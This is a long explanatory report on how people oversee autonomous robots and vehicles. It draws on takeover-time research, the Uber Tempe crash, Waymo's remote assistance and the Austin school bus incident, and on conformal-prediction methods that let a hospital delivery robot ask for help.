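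In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and changed how they apply to robots. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

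Machinery is now largely outside the Act's direct requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The delivery robot's maker should therefore look there for its oversight duties. Medical devices remain under the Act, so Article 14 can still apply to a surgical robot. Makers can generally keep selling a model that was on the market before the rules apply, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

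The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can work safely in a set area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of the machine and warns of danger. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area directly or through a camera. The supervisor's role can therefore fall between watching the robot and being on call. The supervisory function doesn't cover driving the robot down a corridor by remote control, so the hospital should ask the maker which other controls do.

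According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Its requirement for a supervisory function therefore takes effect well before the new rules on high-risk AI.

The UK Act makes the clearest distinction between having a supervisor and not having one. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could control it but isn't doing so while an approved self-driving feature is on. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car properly signals them to. A person in a distant control room can't be a user-in-charge. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act replaces a duty on the person in the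 car with a duty on a company, which might meet it with staff on call. In both cases, another organisation is responsible for whether the vehicle drives safely and legally.

The US directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, whereas an autonomous one, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Autonomous weapons include those that an operator supervises and can halt. They normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks. Having an operator who can halt the weapon may therefore reduce the review it needs beforehand, even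 though sudden attacks leave the operator the least time to act.

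## Testing whether a watching person can step in in time

A technician with a veto can prevent a collision only if the robot stops before it reaches the patient. The robot keeps moving while the picture travels to the console, while the technician notices the problem and reacts, while the stop command travels back, and while the brakes work. The total distance is

*v*(latency + takeover time) + *v*²/2*a*

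where *v* is the speed, *a* is the braking rate and latency is the combined delay of the picture and the command. The table assumes a latency of 0.5 seconds. The hospital's two robots brake at 1 m/s² and the car at 6 m/s².

| Machine | Speed | Takeover in 1 second | Takeover in 3 seconds | Takeover in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 1 m/s | 2 m | 4 m | 11 m |
| Bed mover | 1.5 m/s | 3.4 m | 6.4 m | 17 m |
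| Car | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 35 m | 62 m | 156 m |

With a takeover time of 3 seconds, braking accounts for only half a metre of the 4 metres the delivery robot travels before stopping. Better brakes could therefore shorten that distance by less than half a metre, while a technician who reacted a second sooner would shorten it by a metre.

The same formula gives the time a person has to step in. In two of the earlier cases, the technician has half a second to react to a patient who steps out 1.5 metres ahead, and 59 seconds to stop the robot before it reaches an isolation ward 60 metres away.

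The formula also gives a speed limit. Suppose patients can appear 2 metres ahead and the technician is the only safeguard. With a takeover time of 3 seconds, the robot must go no faster than 0.53 m/s, and a 600-metre delivery takes 19 minutes instead of 10. If that is too slow for the hospital, it needs a robot that brakes by itself.

### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument against relying on a watching person. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies they didn't foresee. People are bad at watching a process in which little happens, but the operator has to do this and then take over when the process fails, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. The problem gets worse as automation improves, because the operator gets even less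 practice and the remaining failures are stranger.

A 1995 experiment tested part of this argument with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then had to manage after it failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. How much control people had kept before the failure made a large difference. The researchers attributed the problem partly to a shift from actively working out what was happening to passively receiving information.

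The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning question is a broader test, covering 18 experiments. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, then checked whether people performed better or worse as the rank rose. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after a breakdown, the average was −0.34. More automation generally improved routine performance but left people less able to recover from a failure.

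The decline looked steepest where the automation went from presenting information to choosing an action, but the correlation of −0.90 comes from only two experiments. It suggests, but doesn't establish, that a technician who picks the robot's detours herself will cope better with a failure than one who watches the robot pick them.

People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, though it rose in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compared several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. Given Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about prediction, a hospital can take the warning seriously without assuming its own technicians will show an effect of the same size.

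Research on drivers gives more direct evidence about attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. All compared ordinary driving with SAE level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on, even though their mental workload did not differ significantly, which suggests that supervising was no easier than driving.

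Some individual studies suggest that drivers' attention gets worse with time or as they become familiar with the automation. In a simulator study of 48 people, glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of the drive with automation on, but not in ordinary driving. In a road study of 32 people, only those with experience of partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. Other studies found no difference in where drivers looked.

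All these participants were drivers inside a car or simulator. A remote technician can't feel a robot braking or hear it scrape a wall, and she is in no danger if it crashes. Both differences could make her less attentive than a driver, although her job may have fewer distractions than a car journey.

### How long takeover takes

The 3 seconds in the time budget are close to the average in driving experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Their 520 average times, for different groups and conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Even the shortest average was longer than the half second a technician would have when a patient steps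 out 1.5 metres ahead.

Much of the range in takeover times comes from how much time people had. The slowest group received a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. In urgent situations, where a collision was no more than 8 seconds away or researchers had asked people to respond as fast as possible, the mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds. A long takeover time therefore does not necessarily mean that someone is a bad supervisor. People often use spare time to check the mirrors and work out what is happening, and several studies found that drivers with very little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

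Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within individual studies, which helps to isolate causes. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while looking at a screen without holding anything added 0.29 seconds. People were about one second faster the second time they had to take over. Age had no clear effect.

Safety depends more on the slowest responses than on the average. Suppose a technician's takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One response in a hundred then takes 8 seconds or longer. During such a response, the delivery robot travels at least 9 metres, more than twice as far as during an average one, and the car travels about 130.

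The slowest reactions on real roads could be slower than those measured in the studies. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't show how likely a crash is, because the dangerous cases are extreme ones, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Some participants never reacted, and the reported averages exclude them. Most of the studies also tested each person more than once, which makes the averages too fast for someone facing a first emergency. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

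### People who see the fault and follow anyway

A person can see a robot make a mistake and still go along with it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm, and the robot directed people towards an exit they hadn't used before. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier.

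In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

The participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't put them in real danger, and nobody had asked them to supervise the robot. Even so, the experiment casts doubt on any plan that relies on bystanders to correct a robot. A nurse who sees the delivery robot turn into the wrong ward could easily think it has new instructions. The hospital should tell staff that they may stop it, and show them how.

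### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

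| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
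| 1.5 | Switches back to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in the car's path, recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

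The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operator training covered this.

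Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the software was designed to slow the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber was relying on the operator to deal with the emergencies its software handled worst, much as Bainbridge had described.

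The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console where she had put it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

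When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the pedestrian and needed about 20 metres to stop at full braking, so even instant braking might not have been enough. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the average takeover time for urgent situations, 2.25 seconds, is near the bottom of that range, so some attentive people would still have reacted too late to stop completely.

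Uber had also removed two safeguards. Until late 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who watched the car's path on a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was on, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with the braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate track test with a dummy, the car also avoided the collision or slowed down significantly.

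### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near an automated machine often absorb the blame for failures they could barely control. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the occupants. The person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots in the Air France flight 447 crash, which Mindell also discusses.

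NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its failure to deal with their complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, but the criminal consequences also fell on the operator rather than Uber. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

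Elish's claim fits only part of this case, because the operator had much more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. She could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, and Uber had forbidden her to use a phone. She had causal power, one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, and she could have gained the necessary knowledge by watching the road.

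The claim applies better to Uber's design than to the operator's use of her phone. Investigators had good reason to call her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", because research consistently shows that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as its failures become rarer. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company that relies on people to do something they predictably do badly shares responsibility when they fail, even if the individual also broke a rule. A hospital that asks one technician to watch a robot for eight hours would similarly share responsibility for an accident.

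### Is partial autonomy a step towards full autonomy?

Car companies disagree about whether a developer should pass through a stage that relies on a watching driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". It says a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because this reveals situations that human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over". A hospital could have the same problem. If a porter always moves a laundry cart before the robot reaches it, the robot can have a month of clean trips on record without anyone learning that it can't get past a cart.

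Waymo didn't name a rival, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* identifies the target as Tesla, which is trying to turn its supervised Full Self-Driving into an autonomous system. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with many years of testing behind it, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route. Waymo's post doesn't compare companies that took the two routes, so its lesson rests on an experienced developer's judgement rather than measured results.

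Supporters of the gradual route argue that profits from supervised systems could speed up the development of driverless ones. *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber*, from the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy, makes this suggestion and reports 1.48 million subscriptions to Tesla's supervised system in the second quarter of 2026, 56 percent more than a year earlier. Supervised cars also drive on many more kinds of road than a small test fleet can, and their drivers can correct mistakes that would otherwise cause crashes.

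Waymo tested cars with people at the wheel for years before removing them, which complicates its argument. But it objects specifically to treating supervised driving as sufficient preparation, especially in a system designed to have a driver. In 2017 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said the company had dropped a driver-assistance product after seeing employees who tested it nap, put on makeup and use their phones at the wheel.

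No one has settled whether the gradual route leads to full autonomy, but there is better evidence about its safety along the way. Ordinary drivers look away more when the car does the driving, and the NTSB cited inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes of level 2 cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. A company that sells partial autonomy to the public therefore can't assume its customers will supervise well. Trained test drivers should do better, but the Tempe crash shows that they also need monitoring.

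The gradual route is easier to justify for a slow robot. If a technician takes 3 seconds to react, the delivery robot travels 4 metres further along the corridor, where it can usually wait safely. A car covers 62 metres in that time and may not be able to stop safely in its lane. The hospital could reasonably begin with a technician watching every trip, as long as the robot's own brakes protect patients and someone records each time staff clear its path.

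### Remedies with measured effects

Warnings help people take over faster, but the size of the effect is less certain because estimates vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover warning shortened the average response by 0.58 seconds compared with no warning. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, gives a reduction of 64.7 percent, a far larger effect. The two reviews also differ on traffic, which lengthened takeover times in the first and shortened them in the second.

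| Remedy | Measured effect | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds faster (Zhang and colleagues) | Five or fewer studies for each kind |
| No device in the hand | 1.33 seconds faster (Zhang and colleagues) | Mostly simulators |
| One earlier takeover as practice | 1.00 second faster (Zhang and colleagues) | The benefit may fade over weeks without a fault |
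| Information projected into the driver's view | 14.8 percent faster (*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*) | May not apply to a remote console |
| Automatic emergency braking | Avoided 17 of 20 simulated collisions (NTSB) | Volvo ran the simulation and assumed ideal sensors |

A warning works only if the machine detects its own problem in time. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any kind of sound to help. Warnings that show where the hazard is had almost no effect on takeover time, though they might help people choose the right response. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting less effort into new kinds of warning and more into preparing drivers and giving them enough time, for example with sensors that detect hazards further ahead.

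Staged warnings, which become more insistent if a driver doesn't respond, have mixed results. In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They learned to respond before the car's attention reminders escalated. But they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the reminders, so a quick response didn't mean that the driver had been watching.

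Monitoring can detect inattention. Uber had a camera facing each operator, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it found from the recordings that 18 people had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But it reviewed recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had reviewed any of the Tempe crash operator's recordings. Uber's figures also don't measure how much sooner a monitored person takes over.

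### A trial for the hospital's technicians

The hospital can measure its own takeover times by staging harmless faults. On a trip with no medicine on board and no patients nearby, an engineer makes the robot take a wrong turn and records how long the technician takes to stop it. The clock should start when the fault becomes visible on her screen, not when she notices it, because noticing is the step most likely to go wrong.

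She has 9 seconds to respond to a hazard that becomes visible 10 metres ahead. The hospital should count any slower response, or any missed fault, as a failure. If the technicians stop the robot in time in 60 out of 60 independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on their failure rate is about 5 percent. That may be acceptable if a failure would only block a corridor, but not if the person watching is the only safeguard against the robot hitting a patient.

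The faults should come at unpredictable times, including late in a shift. In the driving studies, people who could anticipate a request to take over responded about half a second faster, so a trial at a fixed time each morning would overstate how quickly the technicians respond. Spreading the 60 trials over two months would also reduce the effect of practice. Staging faults regularly might also help the technicians notice real ones, since people miss more failures when failures are rare.

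If some responses are too slow, the hospital can lower the robot's speed or keep it to corridors where hazards are visible from further away. At 0.5 m/s, a hazard 10 metres ahead leaves the technician more than 19 seconds instead of 9.

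## Relying on the robot to ask for help

If technicians watching a robot can't reliably stop it in time, a hospital can put them on call instead and have the robot ask for help when it is unsure. This works only if the robot recognizes when it needs help and the technician, having just looked at the scene, gives the right answer.

Companies that run driverless vehicles already rely on the vehicles to ask for help. In what these companies call remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice while the vehicle controls its own motion. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

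### How Waymo's cars get advice

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo responded with a letter and a public statement, *Advice, not control* (2026), which says that its agents do not continuously monitor any car. These documents and Waymo's earlier explainer, *Fleet response* (2024), describe the following steps.

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even if it could confidently proceed.
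2. Software assigns the request to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question.
3. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, which might be which lane a row of traffic cones closes. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
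5. The car compares the advice with what it detects at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent becomes available for the next request, usually from a different car.

An agent's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. The car can also reject advice. In one example from the letter, an agent proposed a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. If a car loses its connection, it should find a safe place to pull over.

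Under the test of contribution, a request for help makes a trip partially autonomous only if the car acts on the answer. The trip stays fully autonomous if the car answers its own question or rejects the advice.

Most agents can't move a stopped car. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based event response team can. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, the team can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

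Without remote help, someone has to go to the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car during the response to a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get in, then nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive to a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes, but that is a long time to block an ambulance.

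### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. They can also nudge the car a short distance, change its route or reboot its systems. Tesla allows remote driving so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or emergency worker to reach it.

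This is teleoperation, so delays matter much more than they do for advice. Suppose the picture and the command take half a second in total to transmit, the remote driver reacts in one second, and the car brakes at 6 m/s². A car moving at 10 mph then travels 8.4 metres before it stops, compared with 1.4 metres at 2 mph. Tesla says its system checks the connection before accepting commands, but it has not disclosed the delay.

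### What the companies disclosed to Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026 by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. Markey had asked how often remote sessions occur and what share of them change the vehicle's plan.

Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the first figure alone, but not to publishing the second, which outsiders would need in order to estimate how many trips are fully autonomous.

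Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. Its vehicles have evidently become better at getting around obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because they now ask for help with other things more often. The drop therefore doesn't show how much help they need overall.

The companies were more open about latency. The table gives the one-way delays in Markey's report, in milliseconds.

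| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 in the other direction | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote *advice*. The delay matters to someone steering a car because, at 30 mph, the car travels 4 metres in that time. It hardly matters to an agent telling a stationary car which lane the cones close. The agent also needs seconds to understand the scene, so a limit on latency alone would leave most of the wait unchanged.

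The report also found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than a US one. In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called on the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate, and announced plans for legislation on latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff.

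Every company also assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His report disputes this, citing an incident in Austin, Texas.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

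An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and another car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident.

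Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent had no US licence or that latency had made the information out of date. Neither is a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car left, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them.

The car had behaved correctly until a person answered its question. It was allowed to reject advice, but this didn't prevent the mistake, probably because that safeguard works better for some kinds of advice than others. A car can reject a path that crosses a cyclist's because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something its sensors left uncertain. In the terms Shekhar and colleagues use, Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice, but this answer worked as authorization to proceed.

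Waymo describes a car asking for more context, even when it could confidently proceed, as a "helpful safety redundancy." Whether asking adds safety depends on what happens when the car and the agent disagree. Suppose the car wrongly judges a bus's active signals to be off in 1 percent of cases, and agents do so in 2 percent. If the agent's answer always prevails, cars pass the bus illegally in 2 percent of cases, twice as often as they would without asking. If the car moves only when both judge the signals to be off, and their mistakes are independent, it passes illegally in 0.02 percent of cases. But it also sometimes waits behind a bus whose signals are off.

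Waymo's cars can pass school buses because of faulty software as well as bad advice. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because a defect could make cars pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing on 9 November 2026 whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) lists 19 violations reported by schools in Austin and six reported by schools in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

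### How a robot can decide when to ask

Every question takes time and may get a wrong answer. If the hospital's technicians are wrong 2 percent of the time, asking them improves a decision only when the robot's chance of being wrong is above 2 percent. The robot therefore needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty, but the AI models that many robots use tend to be overconfident.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a large language model. The model lists several possible next actions, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn these confidences into a set of plausible actions that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

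First, people label the right action in *N* example situations. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. The user then chooses a tolerable failure rate, ε. KnowNo sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as its cutoff, *q*. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

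Suppose the hospital robot has to leave medicine "in the ward locker", but some wards have two lockers. The hospital labels 19 examples and accepts a 10 percent failure rate. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, *q* is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. The three largest scores are 0.62, 0.75 and 0.91, so *q* is 0.75, and the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Possible action | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
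|---|---|---|---|
| Use the left locker | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Use the right locker | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Go to the nurses' desk | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Wait at the door | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| **Actions the robot keeps** | Both lockers | Left locker | None |
| **What it does** | Asks which locker | Uses the left locker | Asks what to do |

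A stricter target makes the robot ask for help more often. For a 5 percent failure rate, *q* is the largest score, 0.91, so the robot keeps any action with a confidence of at least 0.09. On ward B it would keep both lockers as options and ask for help. Nineteen examples are too few for a target below 5 percent, and a 1 percent target needs at least 99.

### What the guarantee depends on

Conformal prediction guarantees that the robot's set of candidate actions contains the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This probability is an average over situations, so a robot could meet a 10 percent error target overall while failing much more often at night. The basic guarantee also averages over the possible sets of examples used for calibration. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter setting, which gave them 99 percent confidence that calibrating on their particular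 examples would meet the target.

The guarantee holds even when the model's confidences are inaccurate, because a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on a set of kitchen tasks, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the robot needed help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

However, the guarantee requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the examples. If the hospital labels its examples on quiet wards and then sends the robot to the emergency department, the guarantee no longer holds. To complete the task, the robot also needs an accurate description of its surroundings, correct answers from the person, and the ability to carry out the chosen action.

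The last of these often failed in the experiments. With a target of 85 percent, the kitchen robot chose a correct plan in 87 percent of trials but completed the task in only 76 percent, still up from 51 percent without help. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. KnowNo raised its success rate from 38 to 74 percent, close to the 75 percent target, but the arm asked for help in 92 percent of trials, so very few were fully autonomous.

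The Austin incident shows what can happen when the person answers incorrectly. People can choose badly even from a good set of options, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers have focused on whether sets contain the right answer and still know too little about how people use them. KnowNo relies on the person to halt the robot if the right action isn't among the options. But a technician who is asked "left or right locker?" may just pick one, even if the robot is on the wrong ward.

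### Newer methods

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot generates several possible sequences of movements and predicts the result of each. A model that handles both images and text then compares the results with the instruction, and can also choose "none of the above". If one sequence is plausible, the robot performs it. If several are, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements. Separating the two kinds of request would be useful in a hospital, because a technician can tell the robot remotely which locker to use, but a porter may have to come if the robot can't open it.

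Yuan and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement in tests with ambiguous instructions over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's confidence. Those methods could choose an action even when every option was bad.

*INSIGHT* (2025) instead tracks how a robot's uncertainty changes over a series of small movements. It finds conformal prediction useful as a baseline but recommends methods designed for actions that unfold over time.

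Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the success or failure of whole tasks to determine when a robot should ask for help. Their software, R2-VLA, predicts how far each intended movement differs from what an expert would do, and asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs complete tasks at many candidate values and counts the failures. It keeps the values with few enough failures to meet the user's target with high statistical confidence, then chooses the one that led to the fewest requests for help.

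This can take a lot of testing. Suppose the hospital wants 95 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of deliveries fail, and tries ten thresholds on the same 60 test deliveries. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at a stricter level, 0.5 percent instead of 5. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of no failures in 60 deliveries would be 0.9^60, or 0.18 percent, so a threshold with no failures passes. The chance of at most one failure would be 1.4 percent, so a threshold with one failure doesn't pass.

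Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA in simulation with three robot models on four groups of tasks, and it met its success target in 11 of the 12 combinations. With one of the models, average success was 62.8 percent without help and 72 percent when the robot asked for help on 49 percent of its decisions. Asking equally often but at random gave 65.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right moments. But the expert that answered the robot's requests was another program, so the results don't account for slow or mistaken human answers.

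R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections for later use. This may make the old threshold invalid, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate with new test runs each time the memory changes. Motional says that paths its agents have reviewed can become training data. A company that trains on its agents' answers has to check them first, because one wrong answer could affect many later trips.

### Mistakes the robot doesn't notice

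A robot that is confident and wrong won't ask for help. Suppose a linen cupboard on a new ward looks just like the lockers in the hospital's examples. The robot assigns a confidence of 0.95 to leaving the medicine in the cupboard, keeps only that action and carries it out. The technician on call gets no request, and the log shows a delivery without any intervention.

The statistical guarantee allows some such mistakes. If the robot chooses a locker on each of 36 deliveries in a shift, a 10 percent target permits an average of 3.6 sets without the right locker. The robot asks for help if a set contains two wrong lockers, which gives the technician a chance to notice, but if the set contains only one, the robot uses it without asking. A fall in requests could therefore mean that the robot has improved or that it has become overconfident.

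People can help find these mistakes by reviewing what the robot did. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this feedback to calibrate a warning system that flags a chosen share of future errors and can trigger a backup safety mode. The warning system doesn't rely on the robot's own confidence, but people have to recognize the errors first, and it could still miss mistakes that look nothing like the ones they marked.

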